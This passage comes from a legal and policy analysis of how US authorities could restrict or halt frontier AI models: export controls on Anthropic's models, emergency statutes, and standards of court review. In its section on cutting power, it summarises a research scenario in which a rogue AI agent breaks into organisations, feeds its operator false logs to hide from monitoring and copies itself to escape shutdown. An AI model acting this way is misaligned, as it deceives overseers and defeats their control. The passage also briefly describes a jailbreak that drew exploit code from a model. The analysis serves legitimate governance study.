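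Neither ground fits the order easily. The emerging-technology section provides for an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies a technology for control. In a letter of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some factual support for a risk from foreign intelligence services, but called a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

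### The evidence

In his letter, Lutnick named a risk but did not give the facts behind it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details in writing, only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

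The evidence came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as making a cyberweapon operable. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

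Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested on writing the exploit succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a foreign intelligence service could already get almost everything the jailbreak provided from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has published no competing test.

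Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had done that work. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that such letters did not require their review.

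The dispute shows how little the "unacceptable risk" standard requires. The regulation doesn't specify how likely diversion must be, how much harm it must threaten, or whether it matters that other models offer the same help. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. The government might reply that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as exceptionally good at cyberattacks, so even a small weakness in Fable's safeguards deserved more concern than one in a weaker model's. That would justify a quick investigation, but it is weak grounds for cutting off users in every country when older models could do the demonstrated task.

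### Eighteen days

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Hegseth celebrated the restrictions as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. That break made it harder to tell whether the government was responding to a danger or targeting a company it disfavoured, particularly because it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

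On 23 June, Legion LegalTech sued. The American company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable. It argued that the order exceeded both the export control statute and IEEPA, and that the models were informational materials.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos again, but the restrictions on Fable remained in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, in which Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

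Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests and answers, that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. According to *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that Lutnick left open the possibility of reimposing the restrictions.

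Legion then dropped its case, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein had found the government's legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review considered it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with a chatbot as a release of technology. That argument is more convincing than the government's for ordinary users, given the bureau's own earlier opinions. The department had a stronger case on foreign employees who handled the weights themselves.

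### From voluntary review to "de facto licensing"

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed the threshold. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

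The administration finished the framework in August. It had still not published it as of 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing sources who described the framework, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

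Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His main example in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is OpenAI. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model broadly. Conner argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional when it had just watched the government restrict its rival. Kessler encouraged that reading at the July hearing. Asked what would happen if a developer skipped the voluntary route, he said companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

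The legal basis is therefore weaker than the practical effect suggests. A president needs no new authority from Congress to invite companies to cooperate, but an invitation cannot oblige them to obtain approval. Trump's order cites only the Constitution and the laws in general, and provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That clause limits only what the section authorises, and the order elsewhere preserves the agencies' existing powers, so the restriction of Anthropic's models does not strictly contradict it, although Conner sees a stark contradiction. The restriction's legal force comes from export control law, and no court has tested whether that law applies to remote access.

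In a letter of 3 August, five senators asked for the standards and legal authorities behind any restriction on an AI model, and what chance a company would have to respond with technical evidence or appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the government must sometimes act fast, but objected that customers and allies could not plan around rules they couldn't see and might turn to Chinese models instead.

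Conner also accepts that a president may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted as this one did. But secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Officials could give one political party's organisation early access as a "trusted partner" and deny it to the other party's, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company the president has invested in.

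The administration has since added public promises. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a plan built on internal controls and independent audits. On 4 December, the White House announced that companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an outside auditor, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These commitments may improve safety, but they don't give the government a new legal power to halt anything.

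### An unreleased model and its foreign staff

In the test case, the voluntary framework would probably never apply. The classified test measures cyber abilities, not how much a model speeds up research. The review also happens before a release, and this developer hasn't planned one. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a system that stays inside the company could improve for months without a review.

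A president could declare an emergency under IEEPA over the foreign theft of advanced models. The company's records would support the declaration, because any foreign government would want a model that can shorten a year of research to two months. The president could then ban foreign dealings in the model and demand records of any that took place. But the speed-up in the company's records is domestic, so to stop the training run itself, the president would need to explain what foreign property it involved. After *Learning Resources*, a vague explanation would be risky.

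An export control letter would be faster and would need no declaration, but the official would have to connect the speed-up to an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The trend evidence shows that the model is becoming more valuable, but not that anyone is likely to steal it. A report of poor security at the company, or of an attempted intrusion, would be better evidence of that risk than another chart of research speed. In practice, the official might not need such a report, because a court probably could not review the strength of the evidence.

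The letter could keep foreign nationals on the company's staff away from the weights and source code. The deemed-export rule is strongest here because these people handle the technology itself. The company might lose many of its researchers at once, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model. The letter could also stop the company from moving the weights to a data centre abroad.

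But the company could continue with its employees who are American citizens or permanent residents. The June order caused a global shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign customers from American ones, whereas an employer can quickly identify which of its staff are foreign. The same order that took a public model offline for 18 days would therefore leave the private one running, with fewer people to supervise it.

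## Public health, communications and electricity powers

Under foreign-threat powers, the developer in the test case could still keep training with its American staff, so an official might look next at domestic emergency statutes. Legislators wrote these for epidemics, dangerous workplaces, war and blackouts. Some are very easy to trigger, but each authorises measures only against its own kind of danger, and courts enforced that limit even during a pandemic.

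### Public health

Federal law has three general frameworks for declaring an emergency, according to LawAI: the National Emergencies Act, the Stafford Act on disaster relief, and the Public Health Service Act. Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services may determine that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or that such an emergency "otherwise exists". The Act gives significant outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks as examples. It sets no evidence standard, though the Secretary must consult health officials as necessary and tell Congress within 48 hours. A declaration lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and officials were still renewing the 2017 declaration on opioids in 2025.

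A declaration mostly gives the department access to money and flexibility. The department can draw on an emergency fund, sign contracts, investigate the cause of an outbreak and relax some of its own rules, but it gains no general power to order a company to stop an activity.

Section 361 of the same Act does allow compulsory rules, without requiring a declaration. It lets health officials make the regulations they judge necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. It lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures".

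In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used section 361 to ban landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay rent. It reasoned that evicted people would move into crowded homes and shelters and spread COVID-19. Congress extended the ban once, by a month, and the CDC then repeatedly extended it without Congress. In August 2021, after the ban lapsed, the agency imposed a new version in counties where the virus was spreading quickly.

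Six justices of the Supreme Court ended the ban later that month in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. They thought the listed measures showed that Congress meant the CDC to act directly against the disease by identifying, isolating and destroying it, whereas evictions affected its spread only indirectly. The majority also asked what limits the CDC's power would have if it could ban evictions, and suggested that the agency might order free grocery deliveries or free computers for people working from home. They wanted clearer authority from Congress for a measure covering at least 80 per cent of the country. This was an early use of what became known as the major questions doctrine. Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the plain words of the statute covered an eviction ban necessary to stop the disease.

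The government lost because the measure was too far removed from the danger the statute addressed, not for lack of evidence. The majority accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting the virus, which by then had killed more than 600,000 Americans.

If someone used an AI model to make a pathogen and released it, the outbreak or attack would clearly qualify for a section 319 declaration, whatever the AI had contributed. A model that could only explain how to make a pathogen is a harder case, because section 319 requires an existing emergency. The Secretary could argue that the model's availability is itself an emergency, but even if that argument succeeded, the declaration would fund tests and treatments and would not shut down the model.

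The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 has a more forward-looking trigger, which lets the Secretary act on a "credible risk" that a disease or other health threat will become an emergency. Trend evidence about a model's skill in biology might well meet that test. But the power only protects people who make and distribute vaccines and other countermeasures from lawsuits, and doesn't allow the Secretary to act against the source of the threat.

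Officials who wanted to disable the model would therefore have to rely on "other measures" in section 361. They could destroy a contaminated sample under that section, but model weights can't infect anyone. For the weights to lead to an epidemic, somebody would have to get the instructions, make the pathogen and release it. That chain is at least as long as the one from an eviction to an infection. The argument is even weaker in the test case, because the company's records show faster AI research and nothing about disease.

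### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, normally takes years to set a safety standard. It can issue an emergency standard at once if the Secretary of Labor finds that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or harmful substances or agents, or from new hazards, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The agency is then supposed to replace it with a permanent standard within six months.

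Courts have examined both findings closely. In 1984 a federal appeals court blocked an emergency standard on asbestos that OSHA expected to save 80 lives in six months. The judges doubted the estimate and thought OSHA could achieve much of the same protection by enforcing its existing rules. OSHA had issued nine emergency standards before the pandemic. Companies or unions challenged six of them, and courts upheld only one of the six in full.

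In November 2021 OSHA ordered employers with at least 100 staff to require either vaccination or weekly testing and masks. The rule covered about 84 million workers, and the agency estimated that it would save over 6,500 lives in six months. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court suspended the rule by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress had authorized the agency to regulate workplace dangers, not a general risk that people also faced at home, at school and at sports events. The majority left room for narrower rules where a job carried a special risk, such as research on the virus or work in very cramped conditions. The three dissenters argued that a danger can be a workplace danger even if it also exists elsewhere.

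The majority never decided whether the danger was grave. An AI rule could fail in the same way, even with strong evidence of danger. The phrase "new hazards" is broad enough to cover an unfamiliar kind of software, but any danger from faster AI research would threaten the developer's employees about as much as everyone else. OSHA would have a stronger legal basis for protecting laboratory staff who test whether a model's instructions for handling pathogens work. That rule might change how the tests are done, but it wouldn't stop a training run.

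### Communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications. The radio power has the looser trigger. The president must proclaim an actual or threatened war, a disaster, a "state of public peril" or some other national emergency, and deem action necessary for national security or defence. The president can then close radio stations, remove their equipment or put them under government control.

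The president must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States before taking control of wire communications. The power ends within six months of the war or threat ending, and Congress can end it sooner. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Powers of President*, a congressional committee report from the time, explains that the president had controlled both radio and wire systems in the First World War, but the authority had lapsed.

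The notes in the U.S. Code list an order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations, which President Truman revoked in 1947. This suggests that the radio power has been used, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section as never used and LawAI reports the same of the radio power. There is no precedent for using the section against a computing company, but the JURIST article warns that a president could revive it on the mere perception of a security threat.

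The main argument for applying the radio power to AI developers depends on the word "device". The power covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, which LawAI thinks could arguably include most of the computers and data centres used for AI. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress adopted the current wording in 1951 to cover equipment that might help an enemy navigate. A rack of AI chips emits some radio noise, but a pilot could not use it to navigate.

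The wire power looks like a better fit, because data centres depend on cables to reach their users. Closing the cables would isolate a model without the government having to show that it was a radio beacon. The obstacle is the trigger, which requires the president to proclaim a threat of war. A president might plausibly do so if a foreign government were using a stolen model to attack American networks, but a domestic company's faster research is not a threat of war. Even if the power were available, a training run inside one building could continue after the outside lines were closed.

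Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, dismiss the Communications Act as a basis for making developers submit models for government review, and expect courts to reject such a stretched reading. Courts might treat a shutdown differently, because closing a facility is closer to the Act's text than compulsory review is. Even so, the government seems unlikely to win in peacetime, given the navigation clause and the war trigger.

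### Federal orders on the electricity grid

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary changes to how the grid generates and delivers power. Outside wartime, the Secretary must determine that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and October 2026. Weather caused 23 of them. One order applied for four hours on each of two days, while a series of orders in Virginia ran for almost 21 months.

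A recent case makes it doubtful that the phrase "other causes" covers a dangerous AI system. In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, to stay open just before its planned retirement. Michigan and environmental groups argued that he could use the emergency power only when an emergency was imminent and no other solution was available, as Canary Media reported. The government's lawyer, quoted by S&P Global, answered that the Secretary need not wait for a blackout and had "sole discretion to determine how much risk is too much risk".

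The D.C. Circuit cancelled the order in September 2026. It limited the power to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response" by the Energy Department in particular, and held that planned retirements were a matter for state regulators. An AI system harming people through the internet would not necessarily put the grid at risk. If it attacked the grid itself, the government would have a much better case and could also consider a 2015 amendment that allows emergency orders against malicious electronic attacks on the power system.

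The Department of Energy has already used section 202(c) to let PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, require data centres to run their backup generators, but not to switch the centres off. *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued in response to a July heatwave, allowed PJM to use this power on data centres and other large customers as a last resort before cutting off other customers. The order exempted hospitals, water treatment plants and similar sites, and expired after four days. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported another order about backup power for large customers in October.

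These orders free up electricity for everyone else while the data centres keep computing. Grid operators know how to cut customers off, and the industry's reliability rules require them to plan for it when supply runs short. But they do it to keep the grid stable, and a data centre running a dangerous model may not threaten that stability.

### Cutting power to a runaway system

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines whether American officials could cut off electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that lawmakers never planned for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because its computers were harming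 people thousands of miles away.

The paper's scenario is deliberately less severe than the end of the world, when officials might simply ignore the law. In it, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it labels as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It has also created so many credentials for itself that nobody has a full list to revoke. The licence gave the original developer no control over the adapted version, so the developer can't shut it down.

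Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six responses. The first five are detecting the problem, revoking the agent's access, having the developer shut down the model, having the data centre's operator shut down the building, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. They consider the legal powers for forced disconnection "ill-suited, untested, or both", which is consistent with the problems with section 706.

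The paper lists five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Officials may not be able to find the machines, because running a model takes far less computing than training one and can be done in many more places, most of them smaller and less visible than a training site. Backup power may also keep the machines on. The paper cites two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. Quartz (2026) describes how facilities in Fairfax County, Virginia, switched to generators all at once, which left PJM and the local utility scrambling to prevent blackouts elsewhere. It is also unclear who could give the order and under what authority. Finally, the paper warns that an agent that can quickly copy itself to other computers may be gone before the power goes off.

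If the companies won't act, the authors think court action is the realistic option, and they call the grid "at best a weak backstop". A judge could order the data centre's operator to shut down both the machines and the generators, which an order to a utility cannot achieve. But court action takes time. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the applicant must present specific facts showing immediate and irreparable harm, and false logs would make those facts hard to collect. The applicant also needs a legal claim. Hospitals and utilities could sue over the break-ins, and prosecutors could rely on computer crime law.

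In the test case, the official would have almost the opposite problem. The developer's machines are probably easy to find, and the model hasn't escaped. But nobody has broken into anything, so there is no obvious claim to bring before a judge. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism is fair for a runaway agent, but for the developer in the test case, the missing legal ground matters more than the practical means of shutting the system down.

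Local governments could create some of the missing authority in advance. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* advises cities to approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or cut it during an emergency. The advice is meant for heatwaves, but a city could write a broader clause, which would also have to cover the data centre's generators.

### A governor's emergency powers

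State governors have broader emergency powers than any federal health or energy official, because states have a general power to protect public safety and don't need to tie each measure to a federal subject such as the interstate spread of disease. California matters most here because several leading AI developers are based there. Under its Emergency Services Act, the governor may proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property is likely to overwhelm any single city or county. The Act's examples include epidemics, energy shortages and cyberterrorism, and it also covers "other conditions". The governor may issue the proclamation only if a local government asks for it or the governor finds that local authorities can't cope.

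The governor then controls all state agencies and can exercise the state's full police power in the affected area. The governor can also suspend many state regulations and commandeer private property, if the state pays its reasonable value. On its face this could include a data centre, so a governor has something close to the requisition power that Congress let lapse in the Defense Production Act. During the pandemic, Governor Gavin Newsom used the California Emergency Services Act to order most Californians to stay at home. In 2021 a state appeals court confirmed that the governor can make new rules in an emergency. The court upheld this power partly because the Act requires the governor to end the emergency as soon as conditions allow and lets the legislature end it by resolution.

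"Extreme peril" can exist before anyone gets hurt. In March 2019, months before the worst of the fire season, Governor Newsom proclaimed an emergency over wildfire risk to speed up 35 tree and brush clearing projects. This is a useful precedent for acting on trend evidence, but California had just been through its deadliest fire on record, and Newsom was waiving rules, not shutting down a business. A governor who halted an AI developer because of its research records would have no comparable disaster to point to. The company could also argue that the order took its property without compensation, restricted its speech or conflicted with federal law. These doubts are one argument for California's proposed shutdown authority.

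Even under a valid order, the governor could restrict only what the company's staff do in California and take control only of machines there. If the model were training in a Texas data centre, the governor could not seize the hardware, and employees outside California could continue the training run.

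## How much proof US courts require

The developer can challenge the order in court, whichever statute the official relies on. A judge will first decide whether to suspend the order, and later whether the law authorised it and whether the evidence was good enough. The developer may also argue that it should have had a hearing first, that the order restricts speech, or that the government must pay compensation. The government can lose despite excellent evidence if the law didn't authorise the order, and it can win with thin evidence if no court examines that evidence closely.

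### The request for a temporary block

A company ordered to stop work will usually ask a court within days to block the order temporarily. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the block, and how that harm compares with the harm to the government and the public if the order is suspended. The judge makes these predictions from whatever both sides can file quickly.

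Two courts ruled differently when Anthropic challenged its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Hegseth had excluded the company in March 2026 under two statutes, one of which sends challenges straight to an appeals court, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. Seventeen days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) blocked the measures before it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion. Its judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

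A developer whose training run had stopped could show that it was losing ground to rivals that kept working, as well as losing sales. But the government would also claim serious harm, and a judge with a week to decide may not want to be responsible for letting a dangerous model's training continue.

### Whether the law authorises the order

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A 1947 statute let him seek an 80-day delay to the strike instead, but he disliked that law and had vetoed it. Congress had considered including a power to seize plants in the same law but decided against it. A government lawyer told the trial judge that courts could not control the president's emergency actions at all, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Supreme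 Court rejected the seizure six to three. The majority didn't need to decide whether a steel shortage would have endangered the troops.

Courts still judge presidential power using the framework from Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances. When the president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" and includes only what the Constitution puts beyond Congress's control.

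A president who halted a training run without citing any statute would be in the zone of twilight at best. The developer would argue for the lowest category by pointing out that Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse. That argument isn't conclusive, because letting an old power expire is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than voting a power down. The government could cite two justices who ruled against Truman. vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* recounts that Justice Burton left open what a president might do when facing an "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and that Justice Clark accepted extensive power in a grave national emergency. Faster research inside one company would be hard to fit into either description.

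In practice a president would cite a statute, and the dispute would depend on its wording. The major questions doctrine, which helped defeat the eviction ban and which three justices applied to Trump's tariffs, makes such a dispute harder for the government to win. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it required "clear congressional authorization" for a plan to move electricity generation away from coal because of the plan's economic and political importance. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI rules might fare in court, Mark and Scher (2025) have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI models. LawAI reaches a similar practical conclusion, giving "no" as its short answer to whether existing powers could support full tracking and licensing.

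The government could argue that an order against one developer raises no major question because it is narrower than a licensing system. But judges also consider what else the same reading of the statute would allow, and a reading that lets a president stop one training run under a phrase about allocating materials would let the president stop all of them.

Courts also no longer accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable, as they did under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. If the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, its view would carry less weight because it previously advised the opposite.

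After *Loper Bright*, judges still defer to agencies on facts and predictions, and to officials when a statute expressly gives them discretion. The Defense Production Act's phrase "necessary or appropriate" gives discretion over whether to use a power, but not over which powers Congress granted.

### Whether the evidence is good enough

Courts review most agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, usually to decide whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise. A second test, for substantial evidence, applies mainly to decisions made after a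 formal hearing. On pure questions of fact, the two tests require about the same amount of support.

Under both, judges look at the evidence the agency had and the reasons it gave when it acted, so an official who acts first and builds the case later risks losing in court. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that the designation would fail even with maximum deference. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it.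 Hegseth had also declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the exclusion under the other statute. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute about a military operation overseas had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

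The wording of the two statutes explains some of the difference. The statute before Lin concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covered manipulation by "any person". The judges also assessed the danger differently. Lin looked for a reason to expect covert sabotage and found none, whereas the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty about how the model would behave. An official with only trend evidence would much prefer the D.C. Circuit's approach. But the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and a court might require more proof from a government that wanted to stop a company's private research.

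Presidential findings often avoid these tests. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion granted by a statute. A developer can still sue the officials who carry out the order and argue that it violates the Constitution or that no statute allows it, but usually can't argue that the president weighed the evidence badly. The exemption for export controls has a similar effect on the Commerce Department's decisions.

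Courts are especially reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists. The National Emergencies Act gives them no definition to apply, officials may have intelligence that judges lack, and a wrong decision could be disastrous. Courts have occasionally decided the question anyway. In 1931 the governor of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oil fields and used troops to limit production, claiming an insurrection. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court held that judges could examine that claim, and agreed with the lower court that the facts did not justify his interference with the wells.

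Courts can also defer less when there is evidence that the government's stated reason is a pretext. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a travel ban largely on the government's stated security reasons, but a year later it found the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census contrived. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* uses the Anthropic dispute to argue for reconciling the two cases. The principle in its title is sensible but hard to apply when officials have both a genuine concern and a grudge.

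### When the government may act before a hearing

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something from it, but emergencies are an old exception. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), health inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the warehouse demanded a hearing first. The Supreme Court allowed the city to act at once because the owner could sue afterwards and recover the poultry's value if it had been sound. The inspectors' opinion would not bind the court in that suit.

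*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a halted training run. A federal statute let inspectors immediately stop surface mining that created an imminent danger to the public or significant, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld this power without requiring a prior hearing. It relied on the need for speed, on standards specific enough to restrain inspectors, and on prompt review, since a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. By contrast, *Bell v. Burson* (1971) involved no urgency, and the Court required Georgia to consider whether uninsured drivers might have been at fault in an accident before suspending their licences.

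Courts decide how much process is due using the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

The developer of an unreleased model has a substantial interest, because the model already exists and the company is using its own property and paying for idle chips. Mark and Scher's doubt about whether a company has a protected interest concerns models that don't exist yet. The risk of a mistake is also considerable, because outsiders can easily misread internal research metrics such as the number of finished experiments. The company could explain these metrics in a day or two, much as Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's belief about remote access.

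The government's interest would be enormous if the danger were real, but the balance depends on whether a few days' delay would increase that danger. Lin noted that officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, since the group could move it. An official could argue that a warning would give the developer time to copy the weights elsewhere. Without evidence of such a plan, a trend measured in months is a poor reason to refuse the developer 48 hours to reply in writing. The D.C. Circuit was more lenient towards the Pentagon and accepted prompt notice with a chance to respond afterwards. The statute in that case expressly allows delayed notice for an "urgent national security interest".

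For rules that cover the whole industry, agencies must also normally publish a proposal and invite comments, but they can skip this step for "good cause". The D.C. Circuit found good cause for rules on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk, even though the government issued the rules more than a year after the attacks of September 2001.

### Code, weights and research as speech

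A developer could argue that code expresses ideas, so stopping work on it restricts speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel treated encryption source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate with each other. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow, and the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Other appeals courts have also protected code but have let the government regulate what the code does when run.

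Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights. Weights consist of trillions of parameters that nobody discusses individually, and they instruct a machine. One counterargument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts may be inseparable. This is more persuasive against rules about a public chatbot's answers than against an order stopping a private training run. If the government bases the order on what the system can do, a court would probably ask only whether the order serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

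An order forbidding researchers to publish would face a far harder test. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Stewart wanted proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Trend evidence would be unlikely to meet that standard. A judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another paper published similar information. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is somewhat more favorable to the government. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without proof that the groups were about to attack.

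A retaliation claim doesn't depend on whether code is speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, relying partly on Trump's and Hegseth's attacks on the company's ideology when they announced the measures. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit rejected the same kind of claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term. A halt is more likely to survive if officials hold companies that praise the administration to the same standard as those that criticise it.

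### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Physical possession is the clearest case, even if it is temporary. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Company* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover operating losses at a coal mine it had taken over during the Second World War to avert a strike. Seizing a developer's chips would probably require payment too. Copying its weights might also require payment, since the Court has treated trade secrets as property.

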